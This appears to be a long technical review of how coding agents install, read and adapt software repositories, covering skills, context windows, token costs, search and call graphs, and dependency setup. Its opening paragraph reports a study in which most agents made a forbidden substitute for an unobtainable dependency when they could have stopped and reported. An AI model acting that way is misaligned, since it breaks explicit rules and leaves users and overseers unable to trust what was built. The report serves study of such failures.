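An agent may disobey even a clear instruction. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a dependency was impossible to obtain and the rules forbade making a substitute. The agents could stop and report the problem, but most made a substitute anyway, whether the rule was in the prompt or in the repository's documentation. The experiments used one model and 16 runs per condition, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

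### When written guidance helps

The written guidance with the best results is the skill, a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills help agents with tasks from eight fields. People wrote the skills, which could contain general expertise but not the answer to the task. In the first version of the study, with 84 tasks and seven pairings of model and framework, skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. In the latest version, with 87 tasks and 18 pairings, they raised it by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%.

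Software engineering gained 11.6 points, less than most fields and below natural science's 28.8. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know a lot about programming from training, which fits the weak results for AGENTS.md. If so, guidance would probably help most with repositories that do something specialised, such as processing scientific signals, where the model has seen few examples.

The average gain is probably higher than skills would produce in general. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks when skills made no measurable difference to the results, which removed many of the cases where skills are useless. The agents were also given the right skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reused 84 of the tasks under harder conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and dropped again when irrelevant skills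 were mixed in.

Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered their pass rates. The average drop was 1.3 points in the first version of SkillsBench. In the latest version, the drop was 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5, and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human-written skills raised the pass rates of the same three pairings by between 18 and 25 points. Li and colleagues traced the losses to skills the agent never reopened, time spent writing skills instead of solving the task, and wrong advice stated confidently.

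Wrong advice is easier to catch in installation than in most tasks, because someone can run the commands and see what happens. But a README rarely comes with a check that its instructions work when replayed from a clean start. *BootstrapAgent* works out how to install a repository and saves the instructions for later agents only if they pass this check. This prevents it from saving a fix that worked only because of something left over from an earlier attempt.

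Length matters too. In the first version of SkillsBench, the pass rate rose by 18.6 points on tasks with two or three skills and by 5.9 points on tasks with four or more. Exhaustive skills lowered it by 2.9 points, though only 140 runs used them.

*Readme_AI* (Vyas, Blattner and Dima, 2025) takes the opposite approach and gives the model nearly everything. The owner of a repository lists its useful source files, web pages and papers in one file, and a tool fetches them all when a user asks a question. Vyas and colleagues tested it on Hedgehog, a little-known C++ library for parallel computing. Without the tool, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described Hedgehog as software for solving differential equations. With it, the model described the library correctly, copying almost word for word from the owner's file. After several attempts, it also wrote a working particle simulator, although the documentation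 has no example of one.

Two requests about one library are too few to be more than a demonstration. But the simulator is an example of the fourth fault, where the documentation is correct but doesn't cover the task, and the model worked around the gap by also reading the library's code and tutorials. This used about 97,000 tokens, three quarters of a 128,000-token context window, before the model had written any code.

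## Does a larger context window remove the problem?

The material on Hedgehog fitted into a single call, but many repositories are far larger. Wang and colleagues blamed limited context windows for much of the trouble agents had with these larger repositories. The leading models of 2026 accept about a million tokens in one call, roughly five times as many as Claude 3.5 and eight times as many as GPT-4o.

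A larger context window raises the limit on what fits in one call, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use a full window well. A long session can also become too expensive, even when every call fits.

### Which repositories fit

The average GitTaskBench repository has 449,000 tokens, which suggests that most of them would overflow an older window. In fact, three large repositories (Faker, SpeechBrain and FunASR) hold 70% of all the tokens in the benchmark, and the median is only about 74,000. The sizes that Ni and colleagues list for each repository give these counts:

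| Context window | Models with about this window | Repositories that fit (of 18) | Tasks on those repositories (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | The GPT-4 version in GitAgent (2023) | 5 | 15 |
| 128,000 | GPT-4o | 10 | 28 |
| 200,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 | 11 | 31 |
| 1 million | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 | 15 | 43 |

So more than half of the repositories already fitted into GPT-4o's window in 2024. Million-token windows also existed that year. *LONGCODEU* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists one for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. They have since become standard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page (2026) gives a window of one million tokens, and AI Toolbox (2026) lists 1,048,576 for the Gemini 4 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input, because the window must also hold the model's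 output.

Scrapy, the largest of the 15 repositories that fit, has 536,000 tokens, so GPT-6 Astra could still take in all of it and have more than 380,000 tokens left for the request, logs and error messages. But people don't always get the full window. According to AI Toolbox, the Gemini app gives users without a paid plan only 32,000 tokens.

### Failures on repositories that fit

GitTaskBench provides a rough test of whether window size matters, because Ni and colleagues ran models with very different windows in the same framework. In OpenHands, Claude 3.7, with a window of about 200,000 tokens, passed 48.15% of the tasks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have windows of a million tokens, passed 42.59% and 35.19%. GPT-4o had the smallest window of the four and came last, but it improved greatly with more time per step.

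These models differ in more than window size, so the comparison can't show that window size is irrelevant. But a million-token window clearly wasn't enough for GPT-4.1, which passed 23 tasks even though the repositories for 43 of the 54 tasks fit entirely in its window. At least 20 of its failures therefore involved code it could have read in full.

GPT-4.1 also used far less than its full context window on a typical successful run. It averaged 466,000 input tokens per completed task, added up across all its calls.

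The results for individual repositories also support this. Faker is far too large for any of these windows, yet OpenHands with GPT-4.1 made an average profit of $5.86 per Faker task. The estimated freelancer's fee was $6.67, so the agent must have done nearly all the work well. On SuperResolution, which enlarges pictures and has only 33,000 tokens, the same agent lost $2.14 per task.

This is partly because a repository doesn't contain everything an agent needs to know. The photograph repository, for example, needed a folder and weights from elsewhere. An agent could read every line of code without learning whether its own installation works.

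### Accuracy on longer code

A model given a long prompt may miss the answer even when it is in the code. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on Python code at six prompt lengths, from 32,000 tokens to a million. The models had no tools and answered in a single call.

LongCodeQA, one half of the benchmark, directly tests putting a whole repository in the prompt instead of using an agent loop. Each prompt contains the repository's files in alphabetical order and a question with four possible answers. The team used GPT-4 to write the questions from GitHub discussions that ended with an explanation, for instance of how a function behaves, rather than a change to the code. They dropped every question that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code, which left 443 questions about 98 repositories.

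In the other half, LongSWE-Bench, the model must fix a bug. The prompt contains the bug report, the files that the real fix changed, and enough randomly chosen files from the same repository to reach the intended length. The model therefore always has the files it needs to change, however long the prompt is. A fix counts only if it passes all the tests that go with the bug report.

These are the percentages of correct answers and successful fixes for some of the models:

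| Model and test | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, questions | 72.6 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 75.2 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, questions | 61.9 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1, bugs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bugs | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bugs | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |

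The best models answered questions about a million tokens of code roughly as well as questions about 32,000 tokens. In bug fixing, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate held steady up to 256,000 tokens and then fell by more than two thirds. GPT-4.1 answered questions about the longest prompts best but fixed almost no bugs at any length, so length can't have been its main problem. Without tools, a model has one chance to write a patch and can't run the tests to see what went wrong.

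Rando and colleagues highlight Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 29% to 3%, but this result is less reliable than it looks. They list the model's window as 256,000 tokens, while Li and colleagues list 200,000. If the smaller number is right, some of the longest prompts may not have fitted, which would partly explain the 3%. The decline from 29% to 15% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens doesn't have this problem.

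Each prompt length also uses different repositories, since the repository counts at the six lengths add up exactly to the total in both halves. The longest prompts therefore come from different projects with different bugs, and bugs in very large projects may be harder to fix.

#### Finding one thing and finding everything

LONGCODEU helps explain why longer code hurts some tasks and not others. Li and colleagues gave nine models about 4,000 problems based on code from 116 Python repositories, with up to 128,000 tokens of code per problem. They used only repositories created after June 2024, so that most of the models would not have seen them in training. The eight task types include listing every function in the code, finding the function that matches a description, and finding the functions that a given function calls.

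Li and colleagues conclude that performance drops dramatically beyond 32,000 tokens, but their results for GPT-4o varied by task. When it had to list every function, its score fell from 85.4 on the shortest code (up to 8,000 tokens) to 31.4 on the longest (64,000 to 128,000). Its score for finding one function from a description barely changed, from 80.5 on the shortest code to 81.8 on the longest, and its score for tracing how a variable changes within a function also held steady.

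Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse, and most of its decline came well before 32,000 tokens. When asked to find a function from a description, its score fell from 81.2 on the shortest code to 38.3 on the next group, which has at most 16,000 tokens.

Tasks about relations between functions produced the lowest scores overall, but some of those scores are hard to interpret. In two of the tasks, the model had to find functions similar to a given function or description. The correct answers were the five closest matches chosen by another model, which turns code into numbers and compares them. Long code contains more near-matches, so a reasonable answer can differ from those five. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's score fell from 72.5 to 34.4 on one of these tasks.

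An agent using an existing repository often needs one specific detail, such as the entry script or the name of an option. This is closer to the tasks on which GPT-4o's performance held steady. Adapting a repository can require understanding more of the code, for example when the agent changes a function and has to find everything that depends on it.

#### The same questions at every length

Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, suspected that multiple choice overstates models' ability, because a model can match the wording of an option to the code. They repeated the LongCodeQA questions, once with the options shuffled and once without options, and had another model judge the open-ended answers. With 32,000 tokens of code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 80.5% right with options and 42.5% without. With 128,000 tokens, it got 79.3% with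 options and 46.7% without.

Removing the answer options reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance far more than quadrupling the code did. Some of the gap may come from questions that have no single right answer without the options. Still, if a model can't explain a 32,000-token repository, a larger window won't fix that.

Maharaj and colleagues also wrote 114 questions about four large Java projects and asked every one of them at six lengths, from 32,000 tokens to about a million. This isolates the effect of length better than LongCodeBench does. The results without options were:

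| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 78.1% | 71.1% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.0% | 57.9% | 73.7% | 61.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | – | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely declined over a thirtyfold increase in length. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about ten points (12 questions) lower on the longest version than on the shortest, with a good deal of noise in between. Maharaj and colleagues made the shorter versions by cutting code off, which may have removed code that the answers depend on. If so, the short versions were harder than they should have been, and the true effect of length is larger than the scores show.

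Results were worse for COBOL, an older programming language. On questions without answer options about COBOL code that calculates Medicare payments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 71.4% at 256,000 tokens to 32.0% at 512,000.

The position of the relevant code also matters. When Maharaj and colleagues put the snippet needed to answer a question at the start, middle or end of 128,000 tokens of COBOL, Llama 3.1 405B answered 40%, 47% and 60% of questions correctly, respectively, without being given answer options. Agents usually read the README early, so its instructions end up near the start of a long history. A model with the same bias might fail to follow them later, though this test covered only open models and didn't involve agents.

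The newest models in these three studies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 still do worse as code gets longer. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Claude Fable 5 that the model "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". This claim is about managing a long job over many calls, partly with the model's own notes, since millions of tokens don't fit into a one-million-token window. It doesn't show how well the model reads a full window.

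Some users still avoid filling the window. Spletzer (2026), in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, describes a December update to Claude Code that offered automatic compaction at 400,000 tokens, even though some models accept a million. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter version that may omit details the agent needs later. Spletzer tries to stay below 200,000 tokens and never reach compaction. This is one developer's habit, and the 400,000-token setting could have as much to do with cost as with accuracy.

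### The cost of a long session

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the framework has to send the whole history again at every step. Eisele (2026), in *More Context, More Cost?*, gives an example with twenty calls. The first sends 10,000 tokens, and each later call sends 10,000 more than the one before. The last call sends 200,000 tokens, but the total is much larger:

$$10{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 10{,}000 \times \frac{20 \times 21}{2} = 2{,}100{,}000$$

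No call in this session requires a window larger than 200,000 tokens. The total number of tokens sent grows faster than the number of calls. Forty calls on the same pattern would send 8.2 million tokens, nearly four times as many as twenty calls.

Published figures for "tokens per task" are usually totals across many model calls, so they are a poor measure of how full the context window was. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 used 9.5 million input tokens per completed GitTaskBench task, almost 50 times what the model's window can hold at once. RepoMaster's reported token savings are also savings in the total, so they don't show that the other agents ran out of room.

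Agents that use many more input tokens don't necessarily pass many more tasks. With the same model, SWE-agent used about 553,000 input tokens per completed task and passed 23 tasks, while OpenHands used about 17 times as many tokens per completed task and passed 26.

Providers reduce the cost by caching: they store the part of the prompt that hasn't changed and charge less to read it again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 to write a million tokens to the cache, and $1 to read them back. Input for Eisele's twenty calls would cost $21 without caching. With perfect caching, the agent would write 200,000 tokens and read back 1.9 million, for a total of $4.40.

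Savings from caching can be smaller in practice. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) measured savings of 35% and 40% for two versions of an agent running Claude 3.7 with unoptimised caching. Ni and colleagues' figure of $29.80 per completed task for OpenHands with Claude 3.7 matches the token price without a cache discount, so the same work could have cost noticeably less.

Loading a whole repository is expensive even with caching. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Putting all of Scrapy into the prompt would cost about $13 on the first call and about $1 on each later call. Twenty calls would cost about $34, not counting what the agent wrote or any output it read. Ni and colleagues estimate that a freelancer would charge $30 for one of the Scrapy tasks.

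### Searching instead of loading

Google Cloud's *Long context* guide recommends starting by "just putting all of the tokens into the context window". Its main example is translation. Given a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 extra sentence pairs in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same material. That task may require the whole grammar, because any sentence can depend on almost any rule.

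Many developers would say that an agent using a repository usually has no reason to load all of it, because it can list the folders, search for a word, and open only the files it needs. Ni and colleagues found some support for this when they compared each repository's size with the number of input tokens that agents used on it. Token use did not rise in proportion to size, and they concluded that an agent can use a repository well without reading all of it. However, they counted only successful tasks, so the comparison can't show how often an agent failed because it searched in the wrong place.

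Härtel's experiment, run in April 2026, compares the two approaches more directly. In one condition, the model received input that Härtel had prepared and answered in a single call. In the other, an agent with the same model received a copy of the repository and a command line, and had up to 50 steps to find what it needed. Both had to classify things that researchers had already labelled by hand:

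- whether a repository is a serious software project or something like homework
- whether a changed line helps to fix a bug
- whether a comment on proposed code discusses a security defect
- whether the purpose of a change is to correct, adapt or improve the software

The agents mostly read selectively, typically using commands that returned only a file's first lines or the lines containing a certain word. Claude 3.7 took about ten steps per case and Mistral Large 3 about six, and none of the agents reached the 50-step limit.

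The agents, which used search, never overflowed their context windows. With prepared input, Claude 3.7 overflowed in seven of 648 cases, Mistral Large 3 in three, and Llama 3.3, which had the smallest window, in nine. These failures made up about 1% of cases.

Overall accuracy was similar whether the models received prepared input or could explore the repository. Mistral's accuracy at judging repositories rose from 70.9% with prepared input (the README and a list of files) to 78.5% when it could explore, but its accuracy at judging changed lines fell from 54.7% to 49.5%. Claude's results differed by only a few points on most tasks.

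On average, the agents cost 1.2 times as much as a single call with Mistral and 2.5 to 3.2 times as much with Claude. But the price of a single call rises with the amount of prepared input, while the agents' costs hardly depended on it. Above about 30,000 tokens of input, the cheaper of the two Claude agents cost less than a single call. Of the 18 GitTaskBench repositories, 13 are larger than that, so by that measure searching would already cost less for most of them.

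The improvement on judging repositories is less impressive than it seems. Claude 3.7 got 82.0% of these cases right when given only the repository's name, and 83.6% when also given the README and file list. Its training data probably included many of these projects. The human labels were also unreliable. Härtel examined 100 cases where at least two of the approaches gave a different answer from the label, and he upheld the label in only 17. In most of the others, either the label needed changing or the instructions allowed more than one answer.

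The experiment also leaves out most of what makes a repository hard to use. The agents never had to install or run the software, and Härtel excluded repositories above 1,000 MB. For two of the four tasks, the prepared input was little more than a message or a comment with its surrounding discussion, so the comparison doesn't show how well searching would do against a prompt containing all the code.

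Searching also works best when the agent knows what to look for. In one of Härtel's cases, a commit message mentioned removing spam and fixing a size check, and the original researchers had labelled the commit a bug fix. The agent opened the commit and found only logging changes and a tidier version of the same check. That agent had a specific commit to start from, but an agent adapting an unfamiliar repository often starts with only the user's request, and the code it needs may be several files away from the first match.

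## How do links inside the code mislead an agent?

Keyword search works when the code an agent needs shares a word with the code it has already found. But often the only connection is that one piece of code relies on the other. Programmers map these connections with call graphs, which link each function to the functions it calls, and module dependency graphs, which link each file to the files it imports. Module dependency graphs are coarser because they don't show which functions are involved.

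### A change that breaks code two files away

Take an invented repository that identifies birds from recordings. It has five files:

- `audio.py` defines the function `load_clip`, which opens a recording. Its one argument is the path of the recording.
- `sources.py` imports `load_clip` and gives it a second name with the line `read_source = load_clip`.
- `models.py` defines two neural networks, the classes `SmallNet` and `LargeNet`, and a function `build_model` that creates one of them.
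- `main.py` imports `read_source` and `build_model`. Its function `identify` calls both.
- `settings.yaml` is a configuration file containing the line `model: LargeNet`.

The module dependency graph has three arrows. `main.py` points to `sources.py` and `models.py`, and `sources.py` points to `audio.py`. Nothing points to `settings.yaml`, because no file imports it. In the call graph, `identify` points to `load_clip`, which it calls by the second name, and to `build_model`.

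Suppose the agent adds a second required argument, the sampling rate, to `load_clip`. `identify` still passes only a path, so it now crashes. A search for `load_clip` finds `audio.py` and `sources.py` but not `main.py`, which contains only the second name. The agent can still find the problem by noticing that name in `sources.py` and searching for it, or by running the program. The call graph links `identify` directly to `load_clip`.

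Something similar happens in real code. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, gave Claude Code 30 requests about a blogging program of roughly 3,500 lines. One was to add a `logger` argument to the constructor of `BaseRepository`, a class that handles database access. The change also affects `database.py`, which creates `BaseRepository` objects. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, read the folder that contains the class but never opened `database.py`. Adding the ten best keyword matches to the prompt didn't help.

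Paipuru's explanation is that the file shares no words with the request. But the graph in the same paper shows that `database.py` imports the file defining `BaseRepository`, so `database.py` probably contains that name. Searching the whole program for the name might have been enough to find it.

On the ten requests with hidden links like this one, Claude Code opened 76.2% of the files it needed, compared with 90.0% on requests where keywords lead to every file. When it could also query a graph of the links, it opened 99.4% of the files behind hidden links. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the prompt told the agent to read every file the graph returned, and a file counted once the agent opened it. Paipuru didn't test whether the changes worked. The 76.2% result is more informative because the agent missed about a quarter of the files even though the whole program would fit into any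 current model's context window.

Real repositories have far more links than the bird example. Ni and colleagues counted an average of 204 files, 1,275 functions, 1,243 dependencies and 8,651 calls per repository in GitTaskBench. The dependencies are import statements, probably including imports of outside packages, since one repository has 34 of them in only seven files. A few large projects raise the averages. The speech toolkit SpeechBrain has 40,552 calls, while the median repository has about 2,700.

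### Links that the graph leaves out

Software usually builds the graph from the source text without running the program, and some links don't appear in that text.

*PyCG* (2021) describes a tool that builds call graphs for Python. In its developers' tests, about 99.2% of the calls in its graphs were real, but the graphs contained only 69.9% of the real calls. *DyPyBench* (2024) reports a larger share of missing calls. Its developers ran the tests of 50 Python projects and recorded which functions called which. PyCG produced a graph for 39 of the projects, and those graphs lacked 51% of the recorded calls.

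Some calls are missing from the graph because the program chooses which function to call while it runs, for example by looking up a name stored in a variable. *NoCFG* (2021) reports that its graph-building tool found 89% of the calls in a set of Python projects, and attributes some of the missed calls to such lookups.

Plug-in registries have the same effect on a larger scale. A registry is a list to which each component adds itself under a short name, so that the main program can pick one without importing it directly. Developers can add components easily this way, but the main program's code may never mention the component it uses.

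Configuration files can also decide which code runs. In the bird repository, `build_model` reads the string "LargeNet" from `settings.yaml`, looks for a class of that name and creates it:

```python
name = settings["model"]
model = globals()[name]()
```

The code never calls `LargeNet` by name, so the call graph has no arrow to it. An agent that relied on the graph might delete the class as unused, and the next run would fail. If the user wanted more accurate results, the agent might improve `SmallNet` and see no change, because the program never uses that class. A keyword search for `LargeNet` does better than the graph here because it finds the line in the configuration file. The search would miss that line if the file said only `model: large` and a registry translated that into a class.

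A graph of the code can also miss links between programs. Python projects often leave heavy calculation to code in C or C++, and a graph of the Python files doesn't cover that code. Links can be missed even within one language. In the photograph repository, `run.py` starts `detection.py` as a separate command instead of importing it, so neither kind of graph would normally connect the two. The agent's early runs failed at that link.

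*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that call graphs could help or mislead an agent looking for faults in Linux. In one case, the computer froze while copying files to a network drive. The fault was two layers below the file-system code, in the part that sends requests to the server. An agent with a call graph followed the calls and ranked the right file ninth on its list of suspects. Without the graph, the same agent missed the file after 42 actions.

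In another case, a wireless card hung when the computer went to sleep. The card's driver loads its firmware without a direct call, so the graph had no arrow to the driver. The agent followed the calls in the graph into general power-management code. When it used ordinary search instead, it ranked the driver first.

Some tasks fall outside every kind of map that Sepidband and colleagues tried. Their examples include editing configuration files, creating a new file, and replacing a name everywhere it occurs.

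### How much of the right code agents find

*LARGER* (2026) notes that command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex rely on keyword tools such as `grep`, which lists every line containing a given piece of text. In a pilot with 20 bug-fixing tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) found that an agent typically kept using `grep` even when given an optional call-graph tool.

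*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measures how much of the necessary code agents find and how much they keep. Experts annotated 1,136 tasks, mostly bug reports, from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, they started from the real fix, traced the functions, classes and variables it relies on, and marked the code someone would need to see. They checked whether GPT-5 could write a working fix from the marked code alone. If five attempts failed, other annotators marked the code again.

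Let $G$ be the marked code, $S$ all the code the agent opened, and $A$ the code the agent listed, just before submitting, as what it had used for its fix. The benchmark then calculates:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{drop} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap G|}{|S \cap G|}$$

Recall is the share of the necessary code on the agent's list, and precision is the share of the list that was necessary. Drop is the share of necessary code that the agent opened but left off the list. Four models worked on 500 of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple framework that gives the model only a command line:

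| Model | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Drop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |

Even the best model's lists lacked more than a quarter of the necessary files. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 also left over 40% of the necessary code they had opened out of their lists. *CONTEXTBENCH* treats this as a failure to use what they found, but an agent can read a function and take it into account without listing it. The recall figures also depend on the agents' own lists, so the agents had probably seen more of the right code than the table suggests.

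An agent can sometimes solve a task without finding all the marked code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36.4% of the tasks even though its lists contained, on average, less than a third of the marked lines. The benchmark favours tasks whose fixes are spread across distant parts of a repository, so recall on ordinary bug reports is probably higher.

The accompanying case studies, all with GPT-5, show two different mistakes. In one, an agent had to fix how Django, a web framework, handles time zones when a project uses several databases. It searched for a function that exists only in the MySQL code and fixed the problem there, but the SQLite and Oracle modules needed the same fix. The agent had listed folders that included both modules and had reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it never opened their code. A call graph might not have helped, since the database modules don't call one another.

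In the other case, an agent found the right class in Requests, a library for web connections, but read only two of the class's methods. It didn't read the constructor, which sets up each new object, and passed the constructor the wrong kind of data. The change broke 26 tests.

### Questions about the whole repository

An agent can find the right files and still not understand how they work together. Hu and Xing (2026) test this in *RepoEviAgent* with 334 questions about 168 repositories in five languages. The agents can search the code and run the program. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the answers, and each answer must include every fact on a required list.

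These are the pass rates overall and for the two largest relevant groups of questions:

| Model | All questions (334) | Interfaces and libraries (60) | Architecture and design (78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 76.3% | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62.9% | 70.0% | 56.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.4% | 61.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 24.9% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

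Every model did worse on architecture questions, where the answer usually depends on code in several modules. GPT-5.5's score fell by almost 24 percentage points. GLM-5.3's fell by only seven, a drop that could easily be chance with so few questions. Following code across files can't be the whole difficulty, because finding the root cause of a fault often requires it too, and both GLM-5.3 (81.8%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (75.0%) had their best scores in that category.

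The models scored lowest on questions about concurrent code, where the order of events depends on what happens during the run. Three of the five models answered none of these questions correctly, but there were only eight questions.

GLM-5.3 may have had an advantage, because Hu and Xing also used it to rate the material the questions came from. The test left out the strongest closed models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The scores don't distinguish an agent that never found the relevant code from one that misread it, and an answer fails if it leaves out even one required fact.

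### Not finding code and misreading it

Studies of failed bug fixes come closer to separating failures to find the right code from failures to understand it, by comparing the agent's change with the one the developers made. If the agent edited none of the same files, it probably didn't find the right place. If it edited the right place and the tests still failed, it probably misunderstood the code or the problem.

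By this measure, misreading is more common in *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a specialised language for business software. In 29.5% of the classified failures, the agent edited none of the right files. In 44.3%, it edited the right part of the right file but got the fix wrong. In a more direct test in *Beyond Localization* (2026), repair systems received the correct location in advance but still fixed fewer than half of the bugs.

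Sepidband and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. They gave Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 4.5, five kinds of repository map in turn. In 124 cases, the agent failed with a map but succeeded without one. In 100 of those, it found the right files but wrote a faulty change. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so some of these failures were probably due to chance.

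Counts like these can hide missed links. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed runs and put 32.9% of them under "wrong or incomplete fix", second to the 35.1% in which agents went round in circles or ran out of budget. A run can count as a wrong or incomplete fix if the agent changed only one of the files that needed changing. The agent that repaired Django's MySQL code would belong there, although its mistake was not looking at the SQLite and Oracle modules.

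Finding code becomes a bigger problem in very large systems. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 design proposals in systems averaging 2.4 million lines. The developers' own versions changed an average of 65 files. The best agents, both using Anthropic's Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks, and the most common cause of failure was not finding all the code that needed to change.

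Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of the relevant files and specifications of the interfaces to build. Success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, but none exceeded 34%. The specifications also told the agents part of what to write, so the file list accounts for only some of the gain. A bug report usually concerns a few files, and agents often reach at least one of them. A change across 65 files gives agents many more chances to miss a link.

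### From fixing bugs to using a repository

In most of these tests, the agent has to change a program's code in an environment the testers have already installed. Someone who wants to use a repository may only need to run one script or call one function correctly, without knowing what else that function calls. The results therefore apply best when the agent has to edit the code to make the program do something new.

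GitTaskBench suggests that having many links in the code doesn't by itself stop an agent from using a repository. Scrapy has 18,376 calls, the third most in the benchmark, yet OpenHands with Claude 3.5 made an average profit of $25.68 per task on work worth about $30. The same agent lost $1.59 per task on SuperResolution, which has only 1,237 calls. Scrapy is well known, which may have helped, so a lesser-known project with as many links might be harder. But agents also made a profit on SpeechBrain, which has the most calls, with all three models for which Ni and colleagues calculated profit.

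The comprehension errors that Ni and colleagues show from GitTaskBench look more like misreadings than failed searches. The agent working with FunASR opened the right class but then misused one of its methods. Another agent, asked to separate two voices with SpeechBrain, loaded a suitable model but passed its three-dimensional output to a function that accepts only two dimensions. The model had also returned one voice instead of two.

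## Why does installing the repository stop so many attempts?

Environment setup accounted for 65% of the failures in GitTaskBench, far more than misunderstood code. People find setup hard too. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which beginners reproducing language-processing research found setup the hardest part and sometimes spent hours on it.

A fixed script can install some repositories. Eliseeva and colleagues wrote two such scripts, which read a project's configuration files, choose a version of Python or Java, and install whatever the files list. By their measure, the scripts were enough for 62 of 391 Python repositories and 309 of 977 Java or Kotlin repositories, while the rest need someone to make decisions.

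### What has to be in place

The first decision is usually which version of the interpreter, the program that runs the code, to use. In an example from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a model reads that a project requires Python 3.6 or later and supports versions up to 3.10, so it chooses 3.9 as a "safe middle-ground". This choice limits which package releases can be installed later, because each release works only with certain Python versions.

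An installer such as pip then downloads the packages a project lists, the packages those depend on, and so on. Many projects list only the packages they use directly, so pip chooses most of the versions.

Packages may in turn rely on system libraries, compiled code that belongs to the operating system and that pip usually doesn't install. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Cargo, the build tool for the programming language Rust, kept failing because the file `libgcc_s.so.1` was missing. Running `apk add libgcc` fixed it, but a project's own list of packages rarely includes such files.

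A program that uses a graphics card also needs a driver, which is installed on the machine itself. Agents often work in a container, an isolated system on that machine, and normally can't replace the driver from there. They have to find a build of PyTorch that works with both the driver and the card. An old repository may require a PyTorch release that predates the card and may not support it.

Machine-learning programs also need their weights, such as the two large archives for the photograph repository. Other programs need a second program running alongside them. *SetupX* describes the Python client for the TerminusDB database. The client's integration tests send requests to a live server, so the agent had to start one in another container before the tests could pass.

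### One conflict, step by step

Take an invented repository that uses two packages, A and B. Both rely on the numerical library NumPy, but A works only with versions below 2 and B needs version 2 or later. The README gives two commands and no version numbers:

```
pip install A
pip install B
```

These commands may well have worked when the maintainer wrote them. NumPy 2 came out in June 2024, and earlier releases of B would have accepted NumPy 1.

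Today, the first command installs A and NumPy 1.26. The second installs the latest B, which needs a newer NumPy, so pip replaces 1.26 with version 2. Pip prints a message that A is now incompatible, but it still finishes with exit code 0, which signals success. If A's developers never declared an upper limit on the NumPy version, pip prints no warning. Such limits are often missing from packages that predate NumPy 2, since their developers couldn't know what it would break.

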